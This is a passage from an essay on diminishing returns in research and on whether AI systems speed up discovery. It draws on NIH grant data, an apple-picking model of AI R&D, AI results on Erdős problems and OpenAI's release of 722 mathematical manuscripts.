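The value of the next problem also falls as researchers use up the list. If 1,000 people work through it, they produce 62 units in the first year, 26 in the second and 10 in the tenth. This effect, called fishing out, is what a low φ describes, and it happens even if the workforce never grows.

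After a century, the 1,000 researchers would have solved the same 100,000 problems, worth a total of 631 units, that 100,000 researchers would have solved in the first year. On a fixed list, a larger workforce reaches the weaker problems sooner but doesn't change their value. The director can raise the value of the marginal problem at once by cutting the workforce, but can't reverse the decline that comes from using up the list.

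New discoveries can add problems to the list. If there are M times as many problems at every level of value, n researchers produce about 2√(M × n) units. When M and n both grow a hundredfold, so does output. Output per researcher then holds steady, just as average ability does when the pool of talent grows in proportion to the number of posts. For example, in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

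Greater ability also lengthens the list of problems. A problem that nobody can solve has an expected value of zero, however important it is. A better researcher or model may have a realistic chance of solving it, which could move it near the top of the list. More copies of the existing model cannot do this if they all fail for the same reason. Speed alone helps less, since a workforce that solves problems twice as fast produces only 41 per cent more value in its first year.

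### Grants just below the line

Funding agencies rank research proposals and fund the highest-ranked first, so their records can show how quickly value falls down the ranking. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for the applicant's record, institution and career stage, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications. Because of these controls, reviewers seem to have recognised differences between the projects themselves.

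That decline is gentle, and it may be gentler still among the best-rated proposals, since Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within the top fifth. Neither analysis includes rejected proposals, which are the ones an expansion would add.

The American stimulus of 2009 came closer to such an expansion. It unexpectedly gave the NIH money for proposals that had narrowly missed funding. Two studies published in 2015 compared these extra projects with ordinary ones and reached different conclusions. Park, Lee and Kim, in *Project selection in NIH*, found that the ordinary projects each produced more publications, and that these had more impact. Danthi and colleagues compared citations per dollar for new grants from a single institute, which funds research on the heart, lungs and blood.

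| | Ordinary grants | Stimulus grants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Publications per grant | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

The stimulus grants in this sample also produced fewer publications each, so the studies conflict less than they appear to. The stimulus grants' output per project was low partly because they had less money and time. Output per dollar may overstate their productivity, because a short project can rely on equipment and staff that other grants have already paid for. Citations per dollar are closer to what a funder needs to know, but Danthi and colleagues had only one institute and 165 extra grants, so they could have missed a moderate decline.

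A steep decline in the value of projects would probably have been detected. The stimulus grants enlarged the programme by 36 per cent. If reviewers had ranked projects perfectly and the kth-best project were worth k^(−1/2), the additional projects would have been worth only 46 per cent as much as the original ones on average. Either the value of projects falls more slowly than that, or reviewers cannot tell which projects are best. In the second case, the decline is small because the original projects were also poorly chosen, as when an employer selects recruits with an unreliable test.

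A larger expansion may bring other losses. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in large fields, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become famous. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

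Chu and Evans suggest that readers who cannot keep up with new work rely on well-known papers instead. If so, the additional papers could be as good as the earlier ones and still have less effect, as competition for readers may have held back American mathematics after 1992. Their figures cannot distinguish neglect of good papers from a decline in the quality of the problems researchers choose.

### The apple-picking model

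A ranked list has a place for every additional researcher, even if the problem is a poor one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a stricter limit on AI agents. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. Humans can find apples at any height, but agents can find only those below a certain height. Let h be the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Then

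apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and humans can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick. Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them five times as fast as humans for the same money (h = 0.4, r_A = 5 and r_H = 1).

| Spending | Apples picked by agents alone | By humans alone | By the best mix |
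|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 39% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 66% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% | 88% |

Agents do better on a small budget and humans on a large one. The best plan is to spend the first 0.2 units on agents and the rest on humans. Beyond that point, another agent costs more than it is worth, and additional agents eventually find nothing.

Cunningham and Shetty of METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimate very loosely that in March 2026 AI agents could make as much progress on a well-studied algorithm as a professional would in a week to a month. A second run on the same algorithm would not add another week's worth, because the first would already have found the easiest improvements.

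Their examples suggest that the agents' improvements were real but shallow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Most of them adjusted existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two of the AI contributions saved about 1 per cent each, whereas a new training method devised by humans had saved 21 per cent.

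A better model can make discoveries that earlier models couldn't, so the theory predicts a burst of progress after each release, followed by a slowdown. The theory leaves out the possibility that one discovery makes others easier to find. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries give agents new things to try, which would smooth out the bursts.

Research on AI could also extend the agents' own reach. In a second version of the model, each generation of agents finds improvements that let the next one reach higher. This process sustains itself only if there are enough improvements just above the current limit for each small gain in reach to lead to a larger one. Otherwise the gains shrink and humans have to find the remaining improvements.

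### Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good field for testing these models because mathematicians publish lists of open problems and computers can check many of the proofs. The most popular list contains 1,217 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, where 652 were open in August 2026.

"Open" on the site originally meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions that Bloom had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). A team led by Google DeepMind then tried 700 of the problems and, in January 2026, reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating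 13 out of 700 as a success rate, partly because some of the 700 were not really open.

In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

Bloom also thinks that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of known techniques. Mathematicians had forgotten some of them until his website made them popular. The early successes therefore fit the apple-picking model, and the problems were minor as well as easy. Exceptions included the unit distance conjecture and two other problems that mathematicians had studied for years.

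Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed difficult and interesting to test whether AI could solve important problems more generally. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a leading journal. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

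Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Two of the problems were easily within Astra's reach and most were beyond it, as in the apple-picking model. But Astra solved the last two problems in the table only once in three attempts, so the limit is not perfectly sharp and repeated attempts can find something new, though they are expensive. The first run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. Some of the spending also went on repeated arguments, since the six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain only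 three distinct ones.

A better model made much more difference than additional attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from a single release by OpenAI. The count includes any that humans solved unaided. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

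That release, on October 6, consisted of 722 manuscripts, mostly by a model that OpenAI has not named or made available. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and most results each took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems.

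Famous problems were not rare among the model's results, though they should have been if it could solve only easy and unimportant ones. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed large step towards the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count in which the release solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Any such ranking is debatable, and the count came out before mathematicians could have checked the proofs.

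Some early reactions to individual results were ecstatic. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would have instantly won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

Later judgements were more mixed. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, and it had produced computer-checkable proofs for only about 300 results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some researchers found explanations that were meaningless and results that others had already published. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible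 that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Much of this criticism concerns the papers more than the problems. A correct but unreadable proof settles a question without giving other mathematicians a method they can use, so it adds fewer new problems to the list than a clear proof would. Mathematicians simplified and extended the unit distance result within weeks, which counters some critics' doubt that anyone can build on the results at all. Nobody can yet tell how many of the 372 families will be as fruitful.

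The problems AI solved in mathematics became more important between January and October, because the models improved faster than they used up the list. These results do not support the idea that AI output grows only by moving to weaker problems. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better models rather than more copies of the same model. Astra's repeated attempts, some with larger budgets, are the closest available test of adding copies, and they raised its total only from two to five of the 68 problems.

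Software security is a useful comparison because its specialists rate the severity of the flaws they find. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that people disclosed 36 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in less than six months of 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025. Of the 15 flaws that METR links to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Yet the overall share of low-severity flaws fell from 78 per cent in 2025 to 61 per cent in 2026. Across software generally, much more searching has led to more disclosures of severe flaws, though these have grown more slowly than disclosures of minor ones.

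### Crowding into the same topics

The director with a ranked list assigns one researcher to each problem, but real scientists choose their own problems and may crowd into subjects where they can publish quickly. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for this pattern in 41 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI, counting older machine-learning methods as AI.

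Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and papers that built on the same earlier work cited each other 22 per cent less. ScienceBlog's *AI Is Making Scientists Stars While Dimming the Light of Discovery* says this is probably because AI needs large data sets, which draws scientists to questions where such data already exist.

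As *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, these are associations and may not be effects of AI. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools and to join popular subjects. The narrowing is also small compared with the difference in individual output. If AI users really do three times as much work on a range of topics only 5 per cent narrower, scientists as a whole could still learn more, though the gain would be smaller than the number of papers suggests.

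Most of the papers in the study used AI to analyse data for questions that people had chosen. Research could narrow further if language models choose the questions, because copies of the same model often propose similar ideas. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of papers on AI has grown faster than the number in other fields, and the AI papers' titles and abstracts have become more alike. That could simply reflect the popularity of language models as a subject.

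AI work in mathematics has concentrated on problems that were already on a list. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) notes a large overlap between the problems AI is claimed to have solved and collections such as Bloom's. Listed problems are easy to pose and their solutions attract attention, but they are not necessarily the most valuable problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics, and that their test does not measure it.

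### Choosing experiments with a fixed compute budget

A mathematician can work with little more than time to think, but most AI research depends on experiments that occupy many chips for days or weeks. A company that runs a hundred times as many AI researchers does not get more chips for experiments by doing so. If it has enough chips for 4,000 researchers to each run one experiment a week, 400,000 researchers sharing those chips could each run one about every two years. They could run smaller experiments, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

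The additional researchers therefore compete to have their experiments chosen. Suppose a company can afford ten large experiments, each researcher proposes one, and the values of the proposals follow a bell curve. Managers choose the ten that look best. The table shows how many standard deviations the average chosen experiment is above the average proposal.

| Proposals | Correlation of 0.5 between managers' ratings and true value | Perfect ratings |
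|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Having a hundred times as many researchers raises the advantage of the chosen experiments from 0.9 to 1.7, but the company still runs only ten experiments. Perfect ratings would raise the advantage as much with the original hundred researchers. So when experiments are scarce, better judgement can help as much as a very large increase in staff.

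Public evidence from AI research fits this picture so far. METR found that discoveries had sped up sharply in software security and somewhat in mathematics, but it saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. Two of these were contests to train AI models quickly, where AI had contributed only a few records. The evidence is limited because AI companies may keep their best methods secret. METR also suggests that discoveries in software security may have sped up because people spent much more on searching for flaws.

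Those who expect copying to work well reply that AI researchers will choose better experiments than people do. If so, extra researchers could help judge ideas even when there are no spare chips to test their own. The calculation supports this reply only if the extra copies improve the ratings. They may not if they share the same blind spots, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were worst at deciding what to do next. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, likewise considers the choice of questions the main obstacle to faster research.

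A better model could improve the ratings, as better models have improved results in mathematics. Training it to judge large experiments would be harder than training it to prove theorems, because a proof can be checked in hours, while an experiment may take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Even with decades of practice, human reviewers predict the success of NIH grants only modestly well, so part of a project's value may be impossible to predict.

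Good judgement about which problems to choose also matters less where researchers can try almost everything. Suppose that a field has a million problems, the kth most valuable is worth k^(−1/2), and each researcher solves one. A thousand researchers who choose the best problems produce 31 times as much value as a thousand who choose at random, but for 100,000 researchers the advantage is only threefold. At three hours of computing per result, OpenAI could pose 4,000 mathematical problems without knowing which ones its model would solve. By contrast, a company with enough chips for only ten large experiments has to decide which ten to run.
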